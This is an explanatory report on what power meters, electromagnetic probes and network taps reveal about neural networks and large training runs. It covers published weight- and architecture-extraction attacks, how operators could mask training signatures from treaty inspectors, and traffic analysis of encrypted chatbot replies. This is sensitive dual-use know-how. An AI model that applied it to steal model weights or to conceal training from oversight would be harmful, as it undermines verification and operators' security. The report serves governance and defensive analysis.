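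Large language models mostly repeat two parts, attention and a simpler block called a feed-forward network. For variants of BERT, an early language model built this way, the sequences needed corrections amounting to 9 percent of their length. Xiao and colleagues expect the method to extend to models such as Llama, whose two parts also stand out in the team's recordings.

### Recovering the weights

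Weights are harder to recover because the signal depends on them only slightly. When a chip replaces one stored number with another, the power it uses varies a little with how many binary digits change. An observer who knows the inputs can guess a weight, calculate how many digits would change for each input, and compare these predictions with the measurements. The best guess is the weight w that gives the highest correlation ρ(h_w, t) between the predicted changes h_w and the measured values t. A single measurement is far too noisy for this, so the method requires repeated measurements.

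*CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) showed that a chip's emissions can reveal the network it runs, using two simple processors of the kind found in household devices. The researchers held a small probe next to one chip, after opening its package to get a cleaner signal. The networks were tiny. One had three inner layers of six, five and five neurons, which the researchers could count by looking at the recorded signal. They identified the activation function, the simple operation that follows each multiplication, by how long it took, which ranged from about 6 microseconds to more than 800. They recovered weights to within 0.01 using known inputs and about 1,000 measurements.

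They also ran the method in reverse, using a known network to recover its input. A single measurement could be enough if the first hidden layer had at least about 40 neurons. For an operator serving an open-weight model, this kind of leak would threaten customers' data rather than the model.

On a GPU, thousands of calculations happen at once and their signals overlap. The strongest published attempt to deal with this is *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026). Earlier attacks modelled the power used by one thread, a single stream of calculations. But a GPU runs threads in groups of 32 that work in step, often with the same weights, so *Kraken* predicts the power of the whole group. It also combines measurements from several moments when the chip uses the same weight.

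The researchers targeted a Jetson Orin Nano running a two-layer network, using a probe beside the chip that took 20 billion readings per second. They recovered all 288 of the first layer's eight-bit weights. A typical weight required between 100,000 and 300,000 traces, compared with millions in earlier work on this kind of chip. By combining three moments, they found one weight after about 10,000 traces. But they chose the inputs and set most of them to zero, so each result depended on only one unknown weight.

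*Kraken* then tried an antenna one metre from an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer GPU, with a sheet of glass in between. The GPU was running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model with about a billion weights. The researchers assumed they already knew seven consecutive weights and looked for the eighth among 5,106 candidates. After two million traces, the correct value ranked first in one of the three parts of the model they examined, and fifth and twelfth in the other two.

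So the signal contains information about the weights of a real language model, but Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting it at this range is not yet practical. Other facts were much easier to read from the same recordings. The number of words or word fragments the model had produced was visible to the naked eye, and larger batches of requests took visibly longer.

The attack is hard to extend to a whole language model. Each stored result in this version of Llama mixes eight 16-bit weights, so guessing them together means searching 2^128 combinations. If an attacker could vary one input and hold the others fixed, the search would shrink to at most 2^44 for each weight, which is feasible, but the attacker would have to repeat it for every weight. The attacker also can't set those inputs freely, because a language model first converts each word into a fixed list of numbers. Horvath and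 colleagues therefore see a likelier target in companies that adapt an open-weight model by changing a small number of its weights, since a thief would have to recover only the changes.

A probe next to the chip may not always be necessary. The 2025 survey describes an attack on a network inside Intel's SGX, a protected area of the processor that other programs cannot read. The attackers used differences in power to tell which neurons were active, then calculated all the parameters from those patterns. But the network ran on an ordinary processor, and nobody has reported the same for a large model on a data center GPU.

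### The experiments side by side

| Experiment | Device | Sensor and distance | Readings per second | Known beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horváth and colleagues, fifteen networks | Jetson Nano | Probe above the chip | 1 billion | The list of candidates; same device for practice | Known model named, 99% |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | A40 data center GPU | Built-in power and temperature sensors | 7 | The list of candidates | Family of language model, 89% on average |
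| Maia and colleagues | Several GPUs, including Titan V | Magnetic sensor, millimetres from the power cable | 47,000 | Size of the input; similar GPU and software | Architecture; 40 of 64 networks with every operation in place |
| *DeepTheft* | Ordinary (x86) processor | Built-in energy readings | About 1,000 | Access to those readings | Architecture of large, deep networks |
| Xiao and colleagues | Five consumer GPUs | Antenna, 1 m, usable to 6 m | 8 million, reduced to 10,000 | Types of layer; best with the same GPU and software | Architecture; 97.6% of readings labelled correctly, 94.0% of settings |
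| Batina and colleagues | Two simple processors | Probe beside the chip | High-speed oscilloscope | The inputs | Architecture and weights of very small networks |
| Horvath and colleagues, probe | Jetson Orin Nano | Probe beside the chip | 20 billion | Architecture; inputs chosen by the attacker | All 288 weights of one layer |
| Horvath and colleagues, antenna | RTX 4090 | Antenna, 1 m, through glass | 4 million | Architecture, inputs and seven neighbouring weights | One more weight in one of three places |

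### Which conditions would hold beside a training run

In these experiments, one device ran the whole network, usually with little else going on. The researchers could practise on the same or similar hardware and software, and the target network was on their list of candidates or was made of parts they had seen. The network was answering requests rather than being trained. The attacks on weights also needed known inputs and many thousands of runs with the same weights.

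Thieves usually have difficulty getting close to the chip, and Xiao and colleagues went to great trouble to work from the next room. Under a treaty, an inspector's probe would sit beside the chip with the operator's consent. Horvath and colleagues point out that metal shielding would stop the leak to a distant antenna, but a treaty probe would be inside the shield. The measurements would also contain less interference from other jobs than those from a shared cloud chip, because accelerators in a large training run normally work on nothing else.

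It would also be fairly easy to practice on the same hardware, at least for chips that others can buy or rent. Matching the software would be harder. When Xiao and colleagues trained their program on networks built with PyTorch, a common software library, and tested it on networks built with TensorFlow, another such library, the share of correctly labelled readings fell from 97 to 67 percent. It fell to about 70 percent on average when they switched to a different generation of GPU. A developer that writes its own low-level software therefore gets some protection, even if it wrote the software for other reasons.

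But training on examples from both libraries restored the accuracy to 95 percent or more, and a verifier might acquire such examples in its ordinary work. The baseline recording that Scher and Thiergart proposed, made while an inspector can see the code, is the kind of labelled trace that a recognition program learns from. An agreement could limit this risk by keeping the inspector who has seen the code away from the recordings, or by letting the recordings leave the site only in a much coarser form.

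Training adds a backward pass and an update to the forward pass used to answer requests, which would complicate the trace. Maia and colleagues did not test this, but they expected that an observer could isolate the forward pass and would then benefit from seeing it repeatedly. A training run repeats nearly the same step many thousands of times, and averaging N similar traces reduces random noise by a factor of about √N. A meter beside a training run might also detect design choices that appear only in training, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network to make it learn more robustly. The laboratory attacks could not detect dropout because it leaves no mark on the finished model's trace.

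The repetition helps much less with recovering weights, because every training step changes them, so measurements from different steps no longer concern the same numbers. The inputs are the developer's own training data, which the observer doesn't know and cannot choose. For these reasons, and because of the scale of the problem, it is very unlikely on present evidence that anyone could steal a frontier model's weights through a treaty meter on its power supply. This reasoning applies less to finished models in service, whose weights stay fixed and which accept text from anyone.

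The shorter each operation is, the faster a meter must take readings. *DeepTheft* succeeded with 1,000 readings per second on a slow processor, while Maia and colleagues thought that anything below 47,000 would miss short operations on a GPU. Large batches make each operation last longer. The hypothetical rack from earlier spends four seconds calculating in each training step. If the forward pass takes a third of that time and goes through 100 layers once, each layer lasts about 13 milliseconds, and a meter would need more than 150 readings per second to detect the repeating pattern of layers. If the operator splits the batch into ten portions and processes them in turn, the meter would need more than 1,500.

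One reading per second is far below either figure. But because of aliasing, instantaneous readings taken over thousands of steps could in principle still reveal the power pattern of a typical step, if the timing of the steps stayed regular to within a few milliseconds. A meter that averaged power over each second would blur most of that pattern.

An operator could also try to hide the trace. Maia and colleagues found that background work on the GPU masked the network once that work took up about half of the chip's capacity, and that useless extra operations misled their reconstruction. Both tricks would slow the chip's useful work, and under a treaty the extra work would also show up in the verifier's compute accounting unless the operator declared and explained it.

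The condition that one device runs the whole network fails most clearly, because a frontier model is too large for one accelerator. Developers divide the model, giving each chip certain layers or a slice of every layer. One chip's trace therefore describes only a fragment of the network, and an observer needs to know how the developer divided the model to scale up from that fragment. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the signals of several GPUs, but leave this for later work. If a treaty put a meter on every chip, the signals would already be separate, whereas a single meter on the rack would add them together.

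## What survives when thousands of chips are metered together

The cheapest place to meter a large training run is a cable that feeds all of its accelerators. The combined reading hides much of the fast detail that a probe beside one chip would pick up, but it makes the rhythm of the training steps much easier to see.

### Two rules of summation

Suppose that each of N chips draws power P + s(t) + n(t). P is the chip's average draw. The term s(t) is a fluctuation that all the chips share at the same moment, such as the dip at the end of a training step. The term n(t) is a fluctuation peculiar to one chip, and independent of what the others are doing. A meter on the common cable records the sum:

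N·P + N·s(t) + [n₁(t) + n₂(t) + … + n_N(t)]

The shared term grows in proportion to the number of chips, N, because it rises and falls on every chip at once. The independent terms partly cancel, since some are up while others are down. Variances of independent quantities add, so if each chip's independent term has a standard deviation of a, their sum has a variance of N·a² and a standard deviation of √N·a.

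Suppose 10,000 chips each draw 600 watts on average, with a shared swing of 300 watts and private fluctuations of about 50 watts. On one chip, the shared swing is six times as large as the private fluctuations. At the common meter, the shared swing is 3 megawatts and the private fluctuations are about 5 kilowatts, so the shared swing is 600 times as large.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) report a nuisance oscillation of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz on a single A100 GPU, which the card's power controller added whenever the load varied. Applying both rules, they expect it to grow only as √N across N cards with independent controllers, while the training rhythm grows as N. Each training step changed the A100's draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts, because a GPU training alone never has to wait for others.

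The same arithmetic makes inference's power draw look smooth when many chips are metered together. Customers' requests arrive at different times and separate copies of a model handle them, so their combined fluctuations grow only with the square root of the number of copies. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that training on large clusters causes repeated power fluctuations across a whole facility and that inference does not create similar patterns.

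### Chips that are slightly out of step

Real chips don't act at exactly the same instant. Suppose their delays follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ, the timing spread. A delay of τ shifts a wave of frequency f by an angle of 2πfτ. Averaged over all the chips, this multiplies the synchronised part of the signal by

exp(−(2πfσ)²/2)

For a spread of 1 millisecond, the factor is practically 1 at 1 Hz, because the delays are about a thousandth of a cycle, and 0.82 at 100 Hz. At 1 kHz, a cycle lasts only a millisecond, so some chips' peaks fall on other chips' troughs, and the factor drops to about 3 in a billion.

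The cancellation is never perfect with a finite number of chips. With N chips, random delays leave an unsynchronised remainder of up to 1/√N of the signal that perfectly synchronised chips would produce, or up to 1% for 10,000 chips. If the delays have a spread of 1 millisecond, the synchronised part of the signal falls below this remainder at about 480 Hz. The meter still records fluctuations above that frequency, but the random delays have scrambled their shape.

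The visibility of a layer of the network therefore depends on how long it takes to run. In the hypothetical run with 100 layers and a five-second step, each layer would take about 13 milliseconds if the whole batch went through at once. This would produce a 75 Hz rhythm, and 89 percent of it would survive the summation. If the operator split the batch into ten portions, each layer would take 1.3 milliseconds, and only about 15 millionths of the rhythm would survive.

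Slower details inside a step survive almost unchanged. The ten portions would repeat about 2.5 times per second, so an observer could count them if power dipped between them. The update at the end of each step might also be visible. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded a single H200 GPU and found that training was most recognisable by this update. They expect memory speed to limit the update, which would make it draw less power than the rest of the step. If so, a longer update would mean more parameters per chip, which could help an observer estimate the model's size if they knew how the operator had divided it.

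But most of the signal that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded from AI work was spread across frequencies up to about 20 kHz, and a cluster with a spread of 1 millisecond would preserve only the lowest few percent of that range.

Splitting the model across chips can cause further cancellation. If half of the chips hold the early layers, half hold the late ones, and the two groups run exactly half a layer apart, one group's power peaks coincide with the other's troughs. The layer rhythm then disappears from the total, even if every chip's timing is perfectly regular.

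### Power swings in real clusters

The best published measurements come from engineers concerned about the electricity grid. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports power readings from racks of H100 GPUs during a large training job. The chips ran close to their rated power while calculating and could fall close to idle while exchanging data. Most of the fluctuation lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz. According to the paper, the swings grow in proportion to the number of GPUs in the job, as the rule for synchronised signals predicts, and can reach tens of megawatts in one data center.

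*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while it calculates and 7 megawatts while it communicates, a swing of 560 watts per chip. If each chip swung by the same amount but independently of the others, the total would typically vary by only about 125 kilowatts.

Jensen and colleagues list other events that every chip shares besides the end of a step: startup, shutdown, restarts after a fault, and checkpointing, when the operator saves a snapshot of the model. Some of these happen every few minutes. A site meter could therefore reveal how often a run breaks down and how long it takes to recover, information the operator may never have declared.

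Researchers without access to such measurements rely on models. The most widely used here comes from Ko and Zhu (2025), *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. In their model, a large training run takes 0.5 to 1.5 steps per second. Calculation fills 55 to 80 percent of each step, and power drops by about 30 percent during the rest. Step length varies randomly by about 10 percent. One training run accounts for 90 percent of the AI load, and smaller jobs make up the rest.

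Ko and Zhu's model is weak evidence about how the power draw of many GPUs adds up, because they assume that most GPUs work in step and treat the whole load as a scaled-up version of one GPU. The only checks available to them were that the results resembled public traces and that researchers at Amazon Web Services and Meta found the results consistent with their experience.

Its numbers also differ from others in the literature. Jensen and colleagues give a drop of 80 percent for an H100, and the rack recording they used for testing repeats about every 22 seconds. Choukse and colleagues put the interval between dips anywhere from a second or less to tens of seconds, depending on job size. A rival can learn something by measuring the step cadence only because it varies among large runs.

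### What the power equipment removes

Equipment between the chip and the site meter stores a little energy, which smooths the power draw. Jensen and colleagues explain that voltage regulators handle processor events shorter than a millisecond. Filters made of capacitors and inductors can smooth changes lasting up to about 50 milliseconds, but they store too little energy to smooth longer ones. Extra capacitors in the power shelves of Nvidia's GB300 racks cover changes of up to 60 milliseconds. Choukse and colleagues note that GPUs can exceed their rated power for about 50 milliseconds at a time, and that the rack's power supplies usually keep these peaks from showing upstream.

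An idealised filter of this kind has a resonant frequency f₀, set by its components. At frequencies f well above f₀, it passes a fraction of about 1/((f/f₀)² − 1) of the signal. The table combines a filter whose f₀ is 20 Hz with the 10,000 chips and the 1-millisecond timing spread. The last two columns give the share of the synchronised signal that reaches the meter.

| Rhythm | Possible cause | After summation | After summation and filter |
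|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | One training step per second | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 75 Hz | Layers of 13 milliseconds | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 100 Hz | Layers of 10 milliseconds | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 750 Hz | Layers of 1.3 milliseconds | 15 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 kHz | Layers of 1 millisecond | 3 in a billion | 1 in a trillion |

The filter weakens the signal and the unsynchronised remainder by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same, but both end up closer to the level of the meter's own noise.

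None of this equipment removes power swings that last for seconds, but operators already have a reason to remove them because they can damage generators. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that puts a battery in the rack's power supply. Each second, the rack's draw from the grid moves a fixed fraction of the way toward what the chips are using. If that fraction were one thirtieth, a swing that repeats every second would shrink to 0.5 percent of its size, and one that repeats every 22 seconds would shrink to 12 percent. Half a percent of a 28-megawatt swing is still about 150 kilowatts, which a patient observer might be able to detect.

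Operators can also give the chips extra work whenever their power would fall. On Nvidia's GB200, the operator can set a minimum power level for each GPU. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, a minimum of 90 percent of rated power increased energy use by 10.5 percent. The hardware allows no higher setting, and short peaks can reach 110 percent, so power can still vary by at least 20 percent of its rated level, and a rhythm could show in that variation. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that a program running alongside the training job went further and completely removed the training pulses on a very large cluster.

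An operator running several jobs can also time them so that their power swings cancel out. According to *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026), delaying the start of a job by a few seconds can substantially change how its swings line up with those of other jobs, and the delay is negligible for a run that lasts for hours.

Extra work on the chips protects the operator wherever the meter sits, because it flattens the power draw itself, while a battery protects only against meters upstream of it. A meter between the battery and the chips would record the full swing. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a meter on the battery would also record the rhythm, since the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps.

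### Recognising jobs on supercomputers

Administrators of scientific supercomputers tried to interpret combined power draw long before anyone proposed doing so for an AI treaty. They wanted to catch misuse and save energy, and they usually knew which programs to expect.

Copos and Peisert (*Catch Me If You Can*, 2020) wanted to detect people using research computers for private purposes, such as mining cryptocurrency. They put one sensor on the supply to a rack of 36 servers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and recorded the current 120 times per second. The servers had ordinary processors, not accelerators. They ran each of twelve test programs 50 times with the same input and trained a classifier on features of the recordings.

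Of the ten programs that ran long enough to test, the classifier recognised three without error when they ran alone. It identified another only 3 percent of the time, often confusing it with a program whose current looked similar. To imitate a busy rack, the researchers then combined the target program's recording with recordings of other programs. Accuracy fell on average, but one demanding program remained recognisable among ten others, with precision and recall of about 93 percent. A large, distinctive job can therefore stand out in a crowded rack, and a frontier training run might do so too. The classifier could identify only programs it had trained on.

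*Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures* (Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues, 2021) tested the same idea on a single IBM server, using wall-socket meters that took 200 readings per second. The classifier scored 98 percent on six known programs by F1, a measure that counts both missed and false identifications. It scored 85 percent in a second test, which used a different version of the programs split into varying numbers of parallel parts. Labelling each degree of splitting separately improved the result, which suggests that a program's power pattern changes with how an operator divides it. An observer trying to identify an AI model would face the same difficulty.

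*Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads* (Karimi, Sattar and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these studies, and its data has the coarsest time resolution. It covers a year of jobs on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The researchers used the scheduler's logs to identify the servers that ran each job, then averaged those servers' power over ten-second intervals. Of about 200,000 jobs, some 60,000 fell into 119 groups of jobs with similar power curves, and a classifier put new examples into the right group 86 percent of the time. However, the patterns soon became outdated. After training on nine months of data, the classifier was right only 49 percent of the time over the next three months.

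Naming one of 119 equally likely groups conveys at most 6.9 bits. Each group also describes a shape, such as steady high power or frequent swings, and several unrelated programs may share that shape. An outsider reading a site meter would not have the scheduler's logs, so they could not separate the jobs. Public labelled examples could help with recognition. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) released monitoring logs from known jobs, most of them AI work, for researchers to practise on.

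As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a case of recovering a neural network's architecture from a meter that covers several accelerators. The published attacks, such as the one by Maia and colleagues, each recorded a single device. The lack of published attacks on clusters is only mildly reassuring, because data center operators keep detailed power measurements private and few outsiders have had the chance to try.

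### Ways around the cancellation

Summation protects the operator least at the rack. A modern rack may hold 72 GPUs, which leaves an unsynchronised remainder of 12 percent of the full signal instead of 1 percent. The chips are also likely to stay more closely synchronised. If each computes a slice of the same layer, they have to combine their results before starting the next one, so none can fall far behind. With a timing spread of 0.1 milliseconds, 89 percent of the rhythm of 1.3-millisecond layers would survive the summation. The 20 Hz filter would then cut it to less than a thousandth, so the operator's protection at the rack depends mainly on whether the meter sits before or after the power supply.

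Rack meters also recover some of the variation that cancels out when a site meter adds together the power draw of different parts of a model. If one rack holds the early layers and another the late ones, separate readings show how each group's power draw rises and falls.

The result depends heavily on the 1-millisecond spread, which is an assumption, since there seems to be no published measurement of the timing between chips in a large run. Groups of chips that synchronise only once per step might drift apart by 10 milliseconds, and the site meter would then be unable to detect even the 13-millisecond layers. If all the chips on the site stayed synchronised to within 0.1 milliseconds, adding their power together would hide little of the signal below 1 kHz.

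An observer can also average many steps of a run. If the chips' delays vary at random from step to step, averaging K steps shrinks the unsynchronised remainder by a factor of √K. At one step per second, a day of recording would raise the frequency at which the remainder overtakes the signal from about 480 to 720 Hz, and a hundred days would raise it to 800 Hz. Reaching 1 kHz would take more than 400,000 years, because the synchronised signal weakens so steeply as frequency rises.

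This calculation overstates the operator's protection if the same chips are always late by the same amount. The remaining signal then repeats, so averaging preserves it. One percent of the signal from 10,000 chips is as large as the signal from 100 perfectly synchronised ones. The remaining signal's shape would still be scrambled, but an observer who could compare it with recordings of known models on the same cluster might recognise it.

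Averaging also requires the observer to line up the steps precisely, but steps vary in length, and each one waits for the slowest GPU. Kimpson and colleagues cite reports that overheating chips and congested networks can slow a run by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours, while temperature changes over a day shift its speed by another 1 or 2 percent. Alignment errors blur the average just as a timing spread does. An observer who could align the steps only to within about 5 milliseconds would keep 6 percent of the rhythm of 13-millisecond layers.

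Side information makes each of these tasks easier. An observer who knows how the power equipment filters the signal can amplify the weakened frequencies, although this also amplifies the noise. Suppose each layer changes the power draw of each of 10,000 chips by 50 watts. If the chips were synchronised, the total change would be 500 kilowatts. Summation and filtering would leave about 34 kilowatts, or 7 percent of that. If the meter's readings had random errors of 50 kilowatts, averaging 100 well-aligned steps would reduce the errors to 5 kilowatts and make the rhythm clearly detectable.

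A site meter that took more than 150 readings per second could, in principle, reveal the number of layers in a run with large batches. It would reveal much less about what happens inside them, because the layers of a language model are mostly alike and their finer structure lies at higher frequencies. Kimpson and colleagues expect meters that inspectors could retrofit to a rack or a site to take about ten readings per second. If such a meter averaged the power over each tenth of a second, it would keep only about 4 percent of what remained of the 75 Hz rhythm. For large batches, slow readings therefore hide the layer count better than metering many chips together does.

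## What network traffic reveals

A power meter measures only the combined power draw of the chips it covers. A network tap collects far more detail because it sits on one cable and can record which machines exchange data, in which direction, how much and when. Encryption hides the content of messages but leaves most of this metadata visible, because switches need the addresses to deliver the data and an encrypted message is about as long as the original.

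A data center carries traffic between accelerators, to and from storage, and to and from users. During a training run, the first two kinds depend mainly on the model and how the operator trains it. Traffic to users depends mainly on what they ask.

### From gradient traffic to parameter count

Large training runs usually keep many copies of the model, called replicas, and give each one a share of the batch. A single replica may occupy dozens of chips. At the end of each step, the replicas have to add up their gradients, which are their corrections to the model's parameters.

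*Demystifying NCCL* (2025), a study of Nvidia's communication library, describes a common method called ring all-reduce, in which each participant sends data only to its neighbour in a ring. With four replicas, each cuts its gradients into quarters. In every round, each replica passes one quarter to its neighbour, which adds its own values. After three rounds each replica holds the finished sum for one quarter, and three more rounds pass the finished quarters around the ring. Each replica has then sent six quarters, or 1.5 times the size of its gradients. In general, each of n replicas sends

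2(n − 1)/n × number of parameters × bytes per gradient

The gradients of a model with 100 billion parameters occupy 200 GB at two bytes each. With many replicas, the factor 2(n − 1)/n approaches 2, so each replica sends about 400 GB per step. If a replica occupies 64 chips, each chip sends about 6.25 GB. An observer who counts the replicas and measures the traffic volume can reverse the calculation to recover the parameter count.

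Reporting only daily totals would hide little of this. At one step every five seconds, a chip completes 17,280 steps a day and sends 108 TB. Anyone who knew the step time, perhaps from a power meter, could divide the total by the number of steps to get the traffic per step, 6.25 GB.

But the observer has to guess several settings. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu et al., 2026) distinguishes the amount of data a model has to exchange from the resulting traffic, which also depends on the network and on how the operator divides the work. Compared with two-byte gradients, four-byte gradients double the volume and one-byte gradients halve it. Compression can shrink it much further, for example by sending only the largest corrections.

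To save memory, operators often store only part of the parameters with each replica, which is called sharding. The chips must then collect the missing parameters for the forward pass, often collect them again for the backward pass, and then distribute the gradients. According to the formulas in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), each of these transfers moves (n − 1)/n times the size of the model. Three transfers would bring the traffic in the example to about 600 GB per replica.

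The traffic a tap captures also depends on where it is placed. If a ring passes through all eight chips of a server before moving on, only one hop in eight crosses a cable between servers. According to *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's library can also arrange the machines as a tree, which spreads the data over the cables differently.

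Gradients may also be a small part of the traffic. In tensor parallelism, several chips split a single layer and exchange partial results throughout the training step. Sequence parallelism splits long texts across chips, which also exchange partial results. In an example from *UB-Mesh* (2025), these two methods produced about 97 percent of all traffic. But operators usually keep tensor parallelism inside a server, so its traffic would not hide the gradients on the cables between servers, where taps are easiest to build.

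### Checkpoints as a second estimate

The observer can check the guesses against traffic to storage. A checkpoint from which training can resume has to contain more than the parameters. With common settings, it holds 14 bytes per parameter: a two-byte working value, a four-byte precise value and two four-byte running averages that guide the updates. Each checkpoint of the 100-billion-parameter model therefore sends 1.4 TB to storage. If the operator saves only one copy, this amount doesn't depend on the number of replicas.

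This estimate is also uncertain, because an operator may save the averages in fewer bytes or save only the working values, which take up 200 GB. But the two volumes together rule out some combinations. The table is for an observer who has measured 400 GB per replica per step and 1.4 TB per checkpoint.

| Assumed method of exchange | Bytes sent per parameter | Implied parameters | Implied checkpoint bytes per parameter |
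|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, four-byte gradients | 8 | 50 billion | 28 |
| Sharding, three two-byte transfers | 6 | 67 billion | 21 |
| Ring, two-byte gradients | 4 | 100 billion | 14 |
| Ring, one-byte gradients | 2 | 200 billion | 7 |
| Ring, two-byte gradients compressed tenfold | 0.4 | 1 trillion | 1.4 |

The last row is nearly impossible, because 1.4 bytes per parameter is too few to hold the working value. Twenty-one bytes would need an unusual checkpoint, and 28 would make sense if the operator saved two copies. The observer's best guess is therefore 100 billion parameters, with 50 or 200 billion as alternatives.

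A parameter count alone is of little use to a rival, but a change in network traffic could be more useful. If gradient traffic halved one week while checkpoints stayed at 1.4 TB, the operator might have found a way to train with one-byte gradients. The readings would give the rival a hint about the method and show when the traffic changed.

Storage traffic also shows how often a run saves its progress and when it reloads after a failure. Reading the training text takes very little network capacity. A batch of four million tokens (words or word fragments), stored at four bytes each, comes to 16 MB, so a much heavier flow would suggest images or video. If a 200 GB file goes out to several other sites soon after a run ends, the operator may be preparing to release the model.

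### How the operator divides the model

The best evidence on what metadata reveals about training comes from *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a tool in daily use. It was designed to find the causes of slow training on a cloud platform whose customers keep their settings private. Switches on such platforms can already record the start time, addresses, size and duration of each flow of data between two machines. The tool uses these records and a map of which chips share a server, without reading the content of the data.

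The analysis begins by grouping all the chips that exchange data, since chips working on different jobs have no reason to communicate. On a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, one minute of network records was enough to identify 19 separate training jobs. The researchers confirmed this with the teams running them.

The tool then works out what each pair of chips is doing. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few layers and passes its results to the chip with the next layers, so the flows between the two chips are small and all the same size. Replicas that combine gradients exchange much larger volumes, in flows of several sizes, at the end of each step. On five jobs of 1,024 GPUs, the tool classified every pair correctly from one minute of data. Pauses between the gradient exchanges mark the ends of the steps. For another 1,024-GPU job, the timeline the tool reconstructed was within 0.3 percent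 of the job's own logs.

An inspector with the same records would therefore learn how many replicas and pipeline stages a run used and its exact step time. Jiang and colleagues tested their tool only on internal customers' jobs, where they could check its answers, and did not try to estimate a model's size. Still, these were real training jobs on large clusters, whereas the published attacks on power readings used single devices.

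Pipeline messages could reveal more than the tool looks for. The data that one stage passes to the next has a size of

sequences × tokens per sequence × width × bytes per value

where the width is the number of values the model uses to represent each token. Suppose a chip sends one sequence at a time, and each message is 75.5 MB. At two bytes per value, this fits sequences of 4,096 tokens and a width of 9,216, but also 8,192 tokens and a width of 4,608. In the standard transformer design, each layer has about 12 times the square of the width in parameters. A 100-billion-parameter model would then have about 100 layers in the first case and almost 400 in the second, which is implausibly many. So a tap might reveal both the width and the number of layers, even if the power meter was too slow to detect any layers at all.

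The calculation works only for standard designs. An unusual architecture would produce message sizes that don't fit the formula, which would show that the design was nonstandard but not how it differed.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many leading language models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then have very many parameters but use only a small fraction of them for each token. As *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (2026) explains, the experts sit on different chips, so the chips have to send tokens to the right experts and collect the results, an exchange called all-to-all.

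*MixNet* (Liao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this exchange between chips on 128 Nvidia H800 GPUs training Mixtral 8×7B, an open-weight model with eight experts per layer. The exchange took 33 to 55 percent of each training step. Some pairs of chips exchanged far more data than others, and the volumes changed from step to step, because they depended on which experts the router chose. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, has no such irregular traffic. An observer could probably tell the two designs apart from traffic volumes alone.

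The exchange also stayed within small groups of chips, because only experts in the same part of the model need to share tokens. But an observer cannot infer the number of experts from the size of a group alone, since in the configurations Liao and colleagues list, groups of 16 chips served one model with 16 experts and another with 64.

Early in training, some experts received much more data than others. The differences shrank as training continued, which the researchers attribute to a term in the loss function that rewards an even spread. A rival could use this pattern to estimate roughly how far a run had progressed, or to notice that a developer was balancing its experts in some other way. DeepSeek-V3, for example, doesn't use the usual balancing term. The load can remain uneven in finished models too. *SigmaTrace* (Baydamirli and Unat, 2026) recorded the traffic of a mixture-of-experts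 model answering requests and found that it differed between servers by a factor of 2.13. The recordings were made with software on the servers, but a tap on the cables could measure the same volumes.

Some operators already send this data in a way that happens to hide the router's choices. The *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes replacing the single large exchange with three stages. Every server first collects the complete data, then discards what its own experts don't need, and finally distributes the rest among its chips. The traffic between servers therefore no longer depends on which experts the router picks. The engineers made this change to speed up training, which ran about 15 percent faster.

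Deliberately concealing traffic requires extra bandwidth. Sending at a constant rate, with dummy data in the gaps, hides volume and timing well. But *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) cites bandwidth overheads of more than 100 percent for such schemes on ordinary internet traffic, and a training run that already spends a third of its time on communication could hardly absorb that much extra traffic. Adding random padding to each message uses less bandwidth, and *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026) uses it for messages between servers. But it would protect a training run poorly, because the run repeats nearly the same exchange thousands of times and the smallest volume a monitor recorded would be close to the true one.

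### What encrypted conversations give away

A customer sends a question to a chatbot all at once, but most services send the reply one token at a time, as the language model produces it. Web encryption adds a small, fixed amount to the length of each message, so an eavesdropper can work out the length of each token without being able to read it.

In 2024 Roy Weiss and two colleagues used the sequence of lengths to guess the words, with a language model proposing sentences that fit those lengths. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), they reconstructed 27 percent of responses and inferred the topic of 53 percent. Other work from 2024 used timing instead, because some services speed up their models by guessing several tokens ahead, which makes predictable text arrive faster.

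Services responded by adding random padding, and some already sent several tokens at a time for other reasons. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested how much an eavesdropper could still learn. The two Microsoft researchers asked 28 commercial models about the legality of money laundering, in 100 wordings, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the size and timing of the encrypted replies, then tested them on wordings not used in training. They scored the results by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 100 percent when a classifier ranks every money-laundering conversation above every unrelated one. The best classifier scored above 97 percent for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71 percent, for one of Amazon's models.

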